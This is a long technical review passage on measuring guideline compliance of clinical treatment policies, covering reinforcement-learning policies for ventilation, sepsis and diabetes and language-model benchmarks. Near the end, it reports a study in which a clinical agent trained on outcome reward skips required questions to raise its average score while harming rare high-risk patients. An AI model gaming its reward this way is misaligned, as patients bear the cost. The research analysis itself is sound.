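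The correction assumes that the cases are independent and that the training and test sets together make up all the data, but the ventilator study sets aside another 20% for validation. If the correlation is instead taken to be the average overlap of two test sets, 0.2, the factor is √6, or about 2.4, rather than 2.8. The correction also assumes, more doubtfully, that a policy's result for a patient depends on the size of the training set but not on which patients were in it. Policies that learn from many of the same patients may share the same mistakes, which would raise the correlation and make 2.8 too small. Different random starts for the clustering lower the correlation, because they add variation that the splits don't share. In simulations with a letter-recognition task, Nadeau and Bengio found that the uncorrected test gave far too many false positives, while the corrected test's rate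 was usually close to the intended one or slightly below it.

This affects the study's significance tests and the intervals for all the learned policies except those that were fully compliant in all 20 splits. For instance, den Hengst and colleagues report p < 0.001 when they compare the estimated outcomes of two constrained policies across the 20 splits. The difference may well be real, but a p-value that treats the splits as independent overstates the evidence for it.

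The interval also describes the average over 20 policies, while a hospital would use only one. In the invented example, a single policy's compliance rate could easily be 4 points above or below the mean, even if researchers knew the mean precisely. Publishing the lowest and highest of the 20 rates would also be useful.

### Errors in recorded values near a limit

A learned policy's settings are known exactly, but the clinicians' settings come from records, which can contain errors. If the limit is 8.5 ml/kg and a clinician's setting of 8.3 is recorded as 8.7, a compliant decision is counted as a violation, and the opposite error would cause a real violation to be missed.

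These errors don't cancel out when most values lie on one side of the limit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 decisions have a true tidal volume of 8.2 ml/kg and the other 100 have 8.8, so the true violation rate is 10%. If the recorded values have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 27% of each group will be recorded on the wrong side of the 8.5 limit. That creates 247 false violations and hides 27 real ones, so the measured violation rate is 32%. Adding more patients would narrow the interval around 32% but would not move the estimate closer to 10%.

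The size of the error depends on what the guideline limits. *Waveform data capture substantial variation in tidal volume and other respiratory parameters* compares hospital records with continuous ventilator measurements in 59 cases. The observed tidal volumes differed by 69 ml on average, or about 1.1 ml/kg at the study's average ideal body weight. Observed volumes are what patients actually breathed, which can differ from the settings clinicians chose. For settings, *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* reports much better agreement between the bedside and the record. In 110 comparisons, the median difference in tidal volume was zero and the largest was 1 ml. The ideal body weight may therefore be the less reliable part of a recorded ml/kg value. In the ventilator study, it was missing for 16.8% of the data, and the researchers filled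 it in from similar records.

Large errors are easier to spot than small ones but often affect the compliance rate less. The recorded tidal volumes in the ventilator study average 8.40 ml/kg with a standard deviation of 7.19. That spread is hard to explain without some absurd values, because less than 1% of the clinicians' decisions in the test data are above 15 ml/kg. Even if all of those are errors, correcting them would change the clinicians' compliance rate by less than one percentage point.

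Small errors around 8.5 ml/kg don't change the rate in this study, because the bins make that limit work like a limit of 10. A bin edge at 8.5 would have made the clinicians' rate much more sensitive to recording errors, since the average recorded volume is only 0.1 ml/kg below that edge.

Researchers can calculate the most that recording errors could change the compliance rate by counting the decisions near a boundary. If no recorded value is off by more than 0.3 ml/kg and 4% of decisions lie within 0.3 ml/kg of the limit, the errors can change the rate by at most 4 percentage points. For rules that depend on the patient's condition, researchers can do the same with measurements such as plateau pressure, counting only decisions where crossing the threshold would change whether the chosen action is allowed.

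## What have studies of clinical policies found?

Published violation rates for learned treatment policies range from under 1% to more than a fifth of decisions. The studies use very different rules and denominators, so readers cannot rank the policies by these figures. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because they show how often a policy would break the rules without enforcement and how well different enforcement methods work.

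### The design of the ventilator study

den Hengst and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They selected adults who spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, with a recorded tidal volume setting and a known outcome at 90 days. This gave 10,581 episodes of ventilation with 165,275 decisions, although an appendix lists only 8,799 episodes. The data cover the four hours before ventilation and the first 72 hours of it, in four-hour steps. As described earlier, a program sorted patients' conditions into 650 clusters and ventilator settings into 343 actions.

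The researchers compared the clinicians' recorded decisions with three kinds of policy. The first came from imitation learning, which copies the clinicians. In each cluster, it gave each action a probability equal to the share of training decisions that used it. The other two came from Q-learning, which estimates action values. One was deterministic, and the other was stochastic, with probabilities set by the softmax formula.

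The two Q-learning methods and imitation learning each had an unconstrained version and a version with an action filter added after learning. Each Q-learning method also had a version with the filter built into learning. Imitation learning had no such version because it doesn't estimate action values. The researchers trained and tested all eight policies on each of the 20 random splits.

### Filtering after learning and during learning

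A filter added after learning changes only the final probabilities:

π_C(a | s) = π(a | s) / c(s) if a is in the allowed set for s, and 0 otherwise.

As before, c(s) is the unfiltered policy's total probability of an allowed action.

To filter during learning, the researchers changed how the program updates its action values. Q-learning goes through the recorded decisions and moves each value Q(s, a) towards the reward r that followed plus the best value in the next state, s′. With the filter, the update is:

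Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] if a is allowed in s, where the maximum runs over the allowed actions a′ in s′.

Q(s, a) = −∞ if a is forbidden in s.

The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less.

The restriction on the maximum matters because an action's value depends on what the policy can do next. Suppose one setting leads to a state where the best action is worth 80 but forbidden, and the best allowed action is worth 50. Another leads to a state where the best action is worth 60 and allowed. A program that learns without the filter prefers the first setting, because 80 is more than 60. If researchers add the filter afterwards, the policy still picks the first setting but can then get only 50. A program that learns with the filter compares 50 with 60 and picks the second.

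### Compliance with and without a filter

The policies that learned with the filter complied fully. Those filtered after learning complied more often than the clinicians, but not always. The caption of the plot showing these results wrongly describes the quantity as the probability of a noncompliant action, which would mean that the fully compliant policies broke the guideline every time. The plot's title is "Compliance", its axis shows the probability of an allowed action, and the study's text describes it the same way.

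The study doesn't give the other compliance rates as numbers, but its counts of chosen settings in the test data narrow them down. If the 72 allowed actions are the ones inferred earlier, 66% of the clinicians' 28,261 decisions had an allowed pair of FiO2 and PEEP, and 81% had an allowed tidal volume. The counts don't show how often both were true, but comparing them within each FiO2 bin puts the clinicians' compliance rate between 48% and 60%.

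The same calculation gives 53% to 67% for the unconstrained deterministic policy. The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the counts whether the policy or the clinicians complied more often. Both ranges are well above the 21% expected from random choice, even though the policy had no information about the guideline. The policy may have learned some compliance from the records, since Q-learning can only learn from treatments that clinicians gave.

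### Why filtering afterwards fell short

When a policy gives no probability to any allowed action, an unconstrained fallback policy chooses the action instead. A deterministic policy does this whenever its preferred action is forbidden, so the fallback makes every decision the filter was supposed to correct. By the estimate above, that would be 33% to 47% of the test decisions. If the fallback chose forbidden settings as often as the clinicians did overall, the filtered policy would still break the guideline in roughly 13% to 24% of decisions.

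An imitation policy needs the fallback only in clusters where no clinician in the training data chose an allowed setting. A softmax policy should never need it, because the formula gives every action a nonzero probability. Yet the researchers describe the versions filtered afterwards as not fully compliant, and they don't exempt the softmax policy. Rounding very small probabilities to zero or leaving out actions that never occurred in a cluster could explain this.

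Researchers can avoid most of these fallbacks by picking the allowed action with the highest value instead of rescaling probabilities. This doesn't require new training, but it still uses values learned on the assumption that forbidden actions would be available later.

### What the filter did to estimated survival

The reward was 100 points for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died. Without discounting, a policy under which 30% of patients died would average 40 points per patient.

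The researchers estimated these scores in three ways. By the first, the model-based fitted Q evaluation described earlier, all three deterministic policies did significantly better than the clinicians. The unconstrained policy scored slightly higher than the two compliant ones, and the policy filtered during learning scored higher than the one filtered afterwards.

The second method, importance weighting, gave no result for the deterministic policy when it had no filter or when the filter was built into learning. The results varied widely for the version filtered after learning. That version probably matched more patients only because its fallback imitates the clinicians.

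The *effective sample size* shows how much data such an estimate really uses. If patient i has weight ρᵢ, it is:

ESS = (Σ ρᵢ)² / Σ ρᵢ².

If nine patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 9, the effective sample size of the ten is 18² / 90 = 3.6. The effective sample size counts as 0 if every weight is zero and is otherwise at least 1. den Hengst and colleagues found averages at or near zero for the deterministic policies, so in most of the 20 splits, no test patient's whole treatment can have matched what the policy would have chosen.

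The third method starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the reweighted records. When every weight is zero, it makes no correction, so for the deterministic policies it gives the same estimate as the first method. The evidence that these policies would save lives therefore comes from one model, with almost no direct check against patients' outcomes. For the stochastic and imitation policies, which matched more patients, reweighting estimated that the compliant versions would perform about as well as the clinicians. This result is less striking than the one for the deterministic policies but more credible, and it suggests that following the encoded guideline did little to worsen outcomes.

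### Why the extra reward did not help

The researchers also tried rewarding the program for moving patients towards the guideline's targets, with the constant c set to values from 0.5 to 6. Larger rewards generally lowered the estimated score, and c = 6 lowered it sharply. They attribute the sharp drop to the size of the extra reward, which could reach 6 × 20 = 120 points over 20 steps, more than the 100 points for survival.

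That explanation doesn't fit the study's formula, under which gains and losses cancel. Because the final state counts as zero, the total over a whole treatment is minus the starting state's value. With c = 6, that total is between −6 and 0. The learned values may not have settled when training stopped, or the program may have calculated the reward differently from the formula. Either way, the result is weak evidence against using a guideline's targets in learning.

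### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and Lawton, 2020) had raised the question of unsafe recommendations several years earlier. It pointed out that learned policies recommend a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, from the patient's current state alone. Whether the recommended dose is an abrupt change depends on the previous dose, which these policies ignore.

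In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) then checked the AI Clinician, a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. They found no expert consensus on which to base limits, so they used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards. Their rules therefore forbid a few dangerous actions and allow everything else. In the table, blood pressure is the mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

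| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decisions at risk | Share in which clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 53.9% |
| Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

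The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians for three of the hazards. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. The researchers repeated the comparison with a range of blood pressure thresholds, because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high pressure. Their test treats decisions as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

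The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a size they found by trial and error. The clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original policy made 20,079, and the retrained policy made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. Thousands of violations remained because a penalty discourages forbidden actions but doesn't rule them out.

The reported total for clinicians may be wrong, because the counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489 unsafe decisions, exactly 1,000 more. Some decisions could count under two hazards, but a typing error seems more likely given such a round difference. If the correct total is 22,489, the retrained policy's reduction would be 16%.

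The choice of denominator makes a larger difference. Festor and colleagues divide by all 984,269 decisions, which gives violation rates of 2.2% for the clinicians and 1.9% for the retrained policy. At most 158,028 of those decisions involved a patient at risk of one of the hazards. Dividing by only those decisions gives rates of at least 13.6% and 12.0%. All these rates were measured on the training data, so they don't show how the retrained policy would do with new patients.

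The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with about 0 for the clinicians. Part of that fall is automatic, because the new score subtracts penalties. We can't tell from the fall whether avoiding the hazards would lead to more deaths.

Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions may have been deliberate. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. Patients with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage may need high blood pressure, and some dying patients probably remained in the data despite the researchers' efforts to exclude them. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. Any dose avoids the first hazard in the table, so the change could be better treatment or just the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

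A later sepsis study, *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024), classifies excessive vasopressor doses and sudden dose changes as unsafe. It reports a high proportion of these actions in some learned policies.

### Rules for prescribing diabetes drugs

Nambiar and colleagues measured compliance more directly in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications*. Their data came from 1,302,461 outpatient visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the policy could leave the current drugs unchanged, raise or lower their doses, or start a drug from one of ten groups.

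Four rules each removed one of these 13 options for certain patients. Two ruled out a drug group for patients with poor kidney function, one applied to patients with pancreatitis, and one applied to patients over 70. The researchers compared conservative Q-learning with DDQN, a standard form of Q-learning that uses neural networks and does not lower the values of rare treatments.

| Rule | Clinicians | Conservative Q-learning | DDQN |
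|---|---|---|---|
| No new metformin-type drug if kidney filtration is below 30 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| No new SGLT2 inhibitor if kidney filtration is below 45 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 88.1% |
| No new GLP-1 drug with pancreatitis | 100.0% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| No new sulphonylurea over the age of 70 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% |

DDQN followed the four rules about as often as a policy that picks at random would. Each rule forbids one option in 13, so random picks satisfy it 92.3% of the time. DDQN did slightly worse than that on two rules and slightly better on the other two.

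Conservative Q-learning has high compliance rates partly because it often recommends no change in treatment. The rules forbid only starting a drug, so "no change" never breaks them, even if the patient already takes the drug in question. Clinicians chose "no change" at 64% of visits, and the policy's recommendations matched theirs 62.5% of the time. The policy recommended stronger treatment at 37.8% of visits where blood sugar was above target. Training it on data in which rare treatments appeared more often raised that share to 76.1% but lowered compliance with the age rule to 93.1%. DDQN recommended stronger treatment at 97.5% of the above-target visits.

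The denominator is unclear here too. The text defines each rate over visits where the rule applies, but the printed formula divides by all visits. The text's definition is probably the correct one. If DDQN's 94.3% for the pancreatitis rule covered all visits, at least 5.7% of visits would have to involve pancreatitis, which seems too high.

Nambiar and colleagues also added a filter that picks the allowed option with the highest value. At least nine options are always allowed, so the filter never needs a fallback and compliance is 100%. With the filter, the estimated score for conservative Q-learning rose negligibly, from 3.65 to 3.70. For the version trained on more varied treatments, it fell from 5.72 to 4.67, but this could easily be chance, because there were only three training runs and their standard deviation after filtering was 1.7.

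The study also includes a sepsis policy, but the researchers did not test any rules on it. They reported only its roughly 30% agreement with clinicians and an estimated outcome score.

### A sepsis filter tested on simulated patients

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) combined a penalty for violations during learning with a filter that checks each action before the policy carries it out. They took four rules from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines. They tested the method on *ICU-Sepsis*, a benchmark that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built from real patient records.

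With the penalty alone, the policy's violation rate averaged 22.88% over five training runs, the lowest among the methods compared. Adding the filter reduced the rate to 0.41% and changed about 21% of the policy's decisions.

These figures are not quite consistent. The abstract reports a 97.2% reduction, but going from 22.88% to 0.41% is a 98.2% reduction, and a 97.2% reduction would have left 0.64%. If every violation is one forbidden decision, the filter would also have to change at least 22.47% of decisions, but it changed only 21%. The researchers may count a decision twice if it breaks two rules, or the filter's early corrections may lead simulated patients into states where the policy breaks fewer rules. The remaining 0.41% may come from states in which no action satisfies all four rules, since a filter that always finds an allowed action leaves no violations.

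None of this changes the main finding that, even after the policy learned with a penalty, the filter changed about one in five of its decisions. The reported survival rate of 78.4% is for the policy before filtering, and the filter's changes could raise or lower it.

When a simulator has a finite number of states, researchers can also calculate some of these quantities exactly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does this for the same benchmark. Its software finds the states a trained policy can reach, then calculates the probabilities of events under that policy using a model checker, which is a program for proving properties of such systems. Applied to a guideline, this method could give the probability that a simulated patient ever receives a forbidden treatment without sampling error, although errors in the simulator would still affect the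 result.

### Newer ventilator policies and limits taken from data

Some recent ventilator studies restrict a policy's actions without encoding a guideline. For example, Roggeveen and colleagues limit changes in PEEP and FiO2 to one step. They conclude that restricting the policy helps prevent potentially unsafe recommendations.

In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) used the records to decide which treatments their policy could choose. The policy controls six ventilator settings, which give 26,880 possible combinations after values are grouped into bins. They kept only the 1,870 combinations that occurred in the data, about 7%. They reason that clinicians avoid dangerous combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, so these don't appear in the records. Removing unseen combinations also prevents the program from overestimating the value of treatments for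 which it has no data.

This is a sensible way to keep a policy close to the evidence, but it doesn't ensure that the policy follows guidelines. A single clinical mistake or typing error is enough to keep a combination on the list. The list is also the same for every patient, so a combination that suits one patient remains available for another whom it could harm. The researchers note that clinicians worldwide follow protective ventilation protocols poorly, so many of the 1,870 combinations may violate such a protocol.

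Yousuf and colleagues also developed versions that choose exact values for settings such as tidal volume. They found that converting bins back into exact settings could move a policy into regions where its predictions are very uncertain. Exact values would also make compliance easier to measure, because researchers could check 8.6 ml/kg against a limit of 8.5 without deciding how to treat a whole bin.

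They handle the patient's condition with a reward instead of a limit. The reward at each step is the weighted share of seven measurements that are in a safe range, with blood pH, for example, counting twice as much as heart rate. The reward is also higher for patients who spend fewer days on the ventilator. In the version published the following year, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2026) chose the reward by weighing several clinical goals against each other. Like the targets in the older ventilator study, these ranges influence what the policy learns but don't forbid any action.

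### The figures side by side

The table gives violation rates from the four studies that counted them. The first row uses the estimates derived from the study's plots.

| Study | Decisions counted | Clinicians | Learned policy without a filter | With rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| den Hengst and colleagues, ventilation | All decisions in the test data | 40% to 52% | 33% to 47% (deterministic) | 0% (filter during learning) |
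| Festor and colleagues, sepsis | All decisions in the training data | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% (penalty only) |
| Nambiar and colleagues, diabetes | Visits where the rule applies | 0% to 1.9% | 0.3% to 1.3% (conservative Q-learning) | 0% (filter after learning) |
| Zhang and Mi, sepsis | Decisions for simulated patients | Not given | 22.88% (already with a penalty) | 0.41% (filter after learning) |

The ventilator rules allow 72 of 343 actions, while each diabetes rule forbids just one of 13. This difference alone could explain why the clinicians in Boston appear to break the rules so much more often than those in Singapore. The two sepsis studies use different rules and different denominators, so we can't conclude that the newer policy is ten times worse than the AI Clinician.

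### What to report when a filter enforces the rules

Once a filter brings compliance close to 100%, the compliance rate mainly reflects the effect of the filter. Two policies can have nearly the same final rate even if one depends on the filter much more than the other. The following invented example covers 1,000 decisions by each policy.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed before filtering | 990 | 700 |
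| Filter picks another allowed action | 10 | 280 |
| Fallback policy acts | 0 | 20 |
| Forbidden actions that remain | 0 | 5 |
| Final compliance rate | 100% | 99.5% |

The unfiltered compliance rate is 99% for X and 70% for Y. This rate measures how much of the guideline's advice the policy learned by itself, and how often the policy would depart from the guideline if the filter failed or couldn't run because a measurement was missing.

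The chance that the unfiltered policy ever chooses a forbidden drug also limits how much the filter can affect outcomes. Nambiar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their diabetes reward, for example, ranges from −6 to 1 per visit, so the total scores of two courses of treatment can differ by at most 70 points over ten visits. If the unfiltered policy has a 5% chance of choosing a forbidden drug at least once in that time, the filter can lower the average score by at most 3.5 points.

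The intervention rate is the share of decisions that the filter changes, including those it passes to a fallback. Here it is 1% for X and 30% for Y. When measured on the same states, it equals the unfiltered policy's violation rate. The two can differ when the filter is running, because each correction may change which states the patient reaches later. Researchers should therefore count interventions with the filter running, at least on simulated patients, and report them separately for sicker patients.

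A policy trained with the filter has no rejected choices to count, but researchers can train a second policy on the same data without the filter and report how often it picks forbidden actions. In the ventilator study, this rate would be the 33% to 47% estimated for the unconstrained deterministic policy.

Studies need to report figures for the fallback separately, because it makes decisions in the states where the learned policy is least useful. For policy Y, the fallback makes 2% of decisions and picks a forbidden action in a quarter of them. These figures show that a better fallback would bring the policy to 100% adherence. If a fallback made 40% of decisions, the study would largely be testing the fallback.

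To measure how a filter changes the estimated outcome, researchers should evaluate the filtered and unfiltered policies with the same method and the same reward, leaving out any penalties for violations. They should also report the effective sample size for both. If a filter lowers estimated survival by two percentage points, the guideline may be too strict for some patients, or the unfiltered policy's advantage may be an error in the model. If the effective sample size is near zero, researchers can't tell from the records which explanation is right.

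## How is compliance measured when the policy is a language model?

To measure a language model's compliance, researchers collect its answers, translate each one into a clinical action and count how many are allowed. A ventilator policy gives each of its 343 actions a probability, so researchers can add up the probabilities of the allowed ones. They can't do this for a language model because it writes text, and nobody can list every possible wording of a clinical action. For example, "Start metformin 500 mg twice a day" and "begin with a low dose of metformin" may be the same action.

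### From an answer to a clinical action

Researchers can avoid much of the translation by restricting what the model may answer. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turns cancer guidelines into multiple-choice questions, so the model answers with a single letter. But the option marked correct may not be the only one the guideline allows. One question, which Bhatt and Zitnik reproduce, is about a very frail woman whose lung cancer has returned after two treatments. The guideline recommends supportive care "±" chemotherapy with one drug or palliative radiotherapy, where "±" normally means "with or without". The correct option is supportive care with those treatments considered. Another option, supportive care alone, counts as wrong although the guideline seems to allow it.

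When the model answers in free text, a clinician or a second language model has to grade the answer. The grader needs instructions for answers that contain several actions, conditions or no action. For example, "continue the tablets unless the kidneys have got worse" is safe advice only if somebody checks the kidneys.

Researchers should also report how many answers they couldn't translate or score. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models question a simulated patient before making a decision. GPT-5.4 completed 74.8% of these conversations in the required format and made the right decision in 23.7%. If unfinished conversations were counted as wrong in the 23.7%, GPT-5.4 was right in 32% of those it finished.

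### Twenty answers per case

If a model answers the same case n times and k of the answers are allowed, k/n estimates c(s), the probability that the model takes an allowed action in state s. In this invented example, a model answers each of three cases 20 times.

| Case | Allowed answers | Estimated c(s) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| B | 17 of 20 | 85% | 62% to 97% |
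| C | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |

The estimated compliance rate over the three cases is 41 out of 60, or 68%. If researchers had sampled only one answer per case, they would have had a one in five chance of seeing an allowed answer to case C and missing the problem.

Testing a model on new cases improves the estimate of its overall compliance rate more than collecting repeated answers to the same cases. Suppose the true rate is 90%. The variance of a single answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, of which 0.05 might come from differences between cases and 0.04 from differences between answers to the same case. With N cases and n answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is 0.05/N + 0.04/(Nn). If researchers collect 4,000 answers by sampling 20 for each of 200 cases, the 95% interval is ±3.2 percentage points. With one answer for each of 4,000 cases, it is ±0.9.

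Annotating cases can take experts a long time. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours annotating the treatment pathways of 121 lung cancer patients. Getting extra answers from a model takes very little effort by comparison.

Li and colleagues, like Bhatt and Zitnik, set their models to pick the most likely next piece of text every time, so each model is a deterministic policy that gives one fixed answer per case. Both studies' results may not apply to a hospital that runs the same model with more random settings.

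### Errors by the grader

Suppose a model violates the guideline in 10% of its answers, and the grader catches 80% of the violations but wrongly flags 2% of the compliant answers. The reported violation rate is then 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.8%. This is close to the true rate only because the missed violations and false flags nearly cancel out, which they generally don't at other violation rates.

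| True violation rate | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 25.4% |

Because of false alarms, a model that breaks the guideline a tenth as often as another appears to break it more than a quarter as often. At a true rate of 1%, about 70% of the flagged answers actually follow the guideline. Collecting more data doesn't correct this error, just as it doesn't correct recording errors near a limit.

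If v is the true rate, s the share of violations the grader catches and f the share of compliant answers it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = v s + (1 − v) f, so v = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

Researchers can estimate s and f by having clinicians grade a sample of the same answers. For a very compliant model, f matters most. If f could be between 1% and 3%, a reported rate of 2.8% is consistent with a true rate between zero and 2.3%. Clinicians would have to check about 750 compliant answers to estimate an f of 2% to within one percentage point. They should also check answers from each model separately, because a grader may miss more violations in fluent, detailed answers than in clumsy ones.

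Chen and colleagues tested their grading method by showing two people 200 pairs of model-written pathways and asking which was better. The method picked the same pathway as the people did 90% of the time, which was also how often the two people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the method ranks pathways sensibly, but it doesn't measure s or f. To match human judgments of whether a step was correct, Chen and colleagues also had to set a different pass mark for each grader, 0.7 for one language model and 0.9 for another.

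### Benchmarks made from guidelines

Li and colleagues started from 55 decision trees that a US network of cancer centres published for 17 cancers. Language models wrote patient descriptions to fit the paths through each tree, and the tree's end points became the answer options. Filtering for quality reduced 16,000 questions to 7,747. The main score, weighted accuracy, gives a question with m options a weight proportional to 1 − 1/m, so a question with ten options counts 1.8 times as much as one with two.

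The quality of the questions is uncertain. Six "medical experts" rated 500 of them, and a model trained on those ratings scored the clinical quality of the rest. According to the appendix, one of the six was a medical student and the others came from biology and population health programmes. One of the study's example questions also gives away its answer, arsenic trioxide, by describing a plan to start the drug before asking for the next step.

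In 2025, GPT-4.1 had the highest weighted accuracy of 25 models, at 62.5%. Bhatt and Zitnik have since measured 70.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out part of the questions.

Chen and colleagues built a larger benchmark, MEGA-CDP, with 42,353 invented cases from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. They tested models on 7,458 of these cases, gave them the guideline text, and scored the steps as well as the final decision. A program lines up the model's steps with the guideline's in order, and a grader rates how well each pair matches, from 0 to 1. The pathway cost is the average of one minus these ratings. If a guideline has three steps and the model skips the first but gets the other two right, the pathway cost is 33%. All steps count equally, so skipping an allergy check raises the pathway cost as much as skipping a formality.

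The models that followed the steps best did not always make the best decisions. GPT-5.4 followed them most closely, with the lowest pathway cost (28%), but only 63% of its decisions were right. Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy, 76%, with a pathway cost of 41%. When models had to ask for the patient's details, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 45%. In one of its conversations, it reached the correct decision despite skipping some steps, adding unnecessary ones and changing the order.

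Models sometimes understand the patient's record but apply the rules badly. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the patient's details, then used program code to find the permitted decisions. The model wrote its advice within that set, much like a policy with an action filter. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, agreement with the correct conclusions on MEGA-CDP rose from 83% to 96%. On MedGUIDE, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 69.7%, because several options can remain after the code applies the rules. Chen and colleagues had measured 61% accuracy for Qwen3-8B on MEGA-CDP, so figures from different studies aren't comparable even when the benchmark is the same.

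### Training on the steps and the answer

Bhatt and Zitnik trained another model, Qwen3-14B, in several ways to see whether it could learn both the right answers and the guideline's steps. They scored its answers and its steps on MedGUIDE.

| Training | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Examples of correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Examples of correct answers and steps | 64.0 | 71.3 |
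| The same, then reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Adding the steps to the examples raised adherence by 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14. A model can therefore get better at following a guideline's steps while getting worse at choosing the treatment, partly because a valid series of steps doesn't always determine the answer.

GUIDER, the researchers' own method, gives the same model two roles. As the "controller", it writes four possible series of steps for a case and learns from a reference series that the researchers took from the guideline. As the "policy", it writes its own steps and an answer without seeing the controller's. The reward is:

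R = A × (1 + 0.2 P).

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so good steps score nothing if the answer is wrong. P measures how many words the policy's steps share with the controller's, giving more weight to controller versions that cover more of the reference series. Comparing the policy with four versions allows for different valid routes to the same answer. But shared words are a crude measure of agreement, as Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge. "Poor performance status" and "ECOG 3" both describe a frail patient but have no words in common.

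GPT-5.4 scored adherence by grading the model's steps from 0 to 5. A 5 means all the key steps are present in an equivalent order, and a 3 means an important one is missing. The published figures appear to be on a scale of 0 to 100. If they are the grades multiplied by 20, GUIDER's 73.5 is an average grade of about 3.7. This differs from a compliance rate of 73.5%, because the same average could come from many small omissions or from a minority of useless answers.

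The grader compared each answer with only one reference series, so it may have marked down valid alternatives. It also had the correct answer and the model's answer, which could have influenced its grades for the steps.

### Models that ask questions before they decide

Suppose a guideline requires a recent kidney test before a doctor renews a prescription, and 90% of patients have normal results. A model that always renews without asking about the test makes the right final decision for 90% of patients, but it never follows the guideline. The state contains only the information available to the policy, so renewing without a test result should count as a violation even if the result would have been normal. Researchers can detect this violation only by checking the whole conversation.

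*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studies what happens when training rewards only the outcome of such conversations, using a small medical language model and three simulated tasks. At each turn, the model either asks for one finding or makes its final decision. Its score is the value of that decision for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question. The table shows the results before and after reinforcement learning with this score.

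| Task | Questions per case | Average score | Score for high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing chest or abdominal pain | 2.5 → 1.8 | 0.251 → 0.285 | 0.160 → 0.098 |
| Renewing a prescription | 2.8 → 1.3 | 0.318 → 0.431 | 0.195 → 0.032 |
| Choosing a blood thinner dose | 2.8 → 1.4 | −0.022 → −0.012 | 0.396 → 0.627 |

In all three tasks, the model asked fewer questions and its average score rose. In one case of abdominal pain, the best strategy was to ask four questions and then start emergency treatment. In six of its 12 attempts, the trained model asked one question and admitted the patient without that treatment.

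The average can rise because high-risk patients are rare, making up 2 of the 60 test cases in the pain task. Asking two fewer questions in every case saves 60 × 0.06 = 3.6 points. If decisions for the other patients stayed the same, the average would rise even if the two high-risk patients lost 1.7 points each. With only two such patients, the measured fall in their score is weak evidence by itself. The fall in the number of questions is better supported because it is an average over three training runs.

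For the blood thinner, patients at high risk of clots did better after the model was trained, but it asked just one question in 91% of conversations. Murphy and Saenz attribute the improvement to aggressive treatment with little information about the patient. This policy helps people who are likely to have clots but can cause bleeding in others.

Rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition raised the average score in the pain task to 0.313, but the model still asked only 2.1 questions, compared with about 3.9 for the best strategy. In the blood thinner task, setting this reward too high made the model ask 4.1 questions, more than the best strategy needed, and its score fell to −0.091.

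Murphy and Saenz also counted the cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score. For high-risk patients in the prescription task, this share was 100% both before and after reinforcement learning, although the average score for these patients fell by more than 80%. A real patient gets only one attempt, whereas a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12.

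### Written cases and real patients

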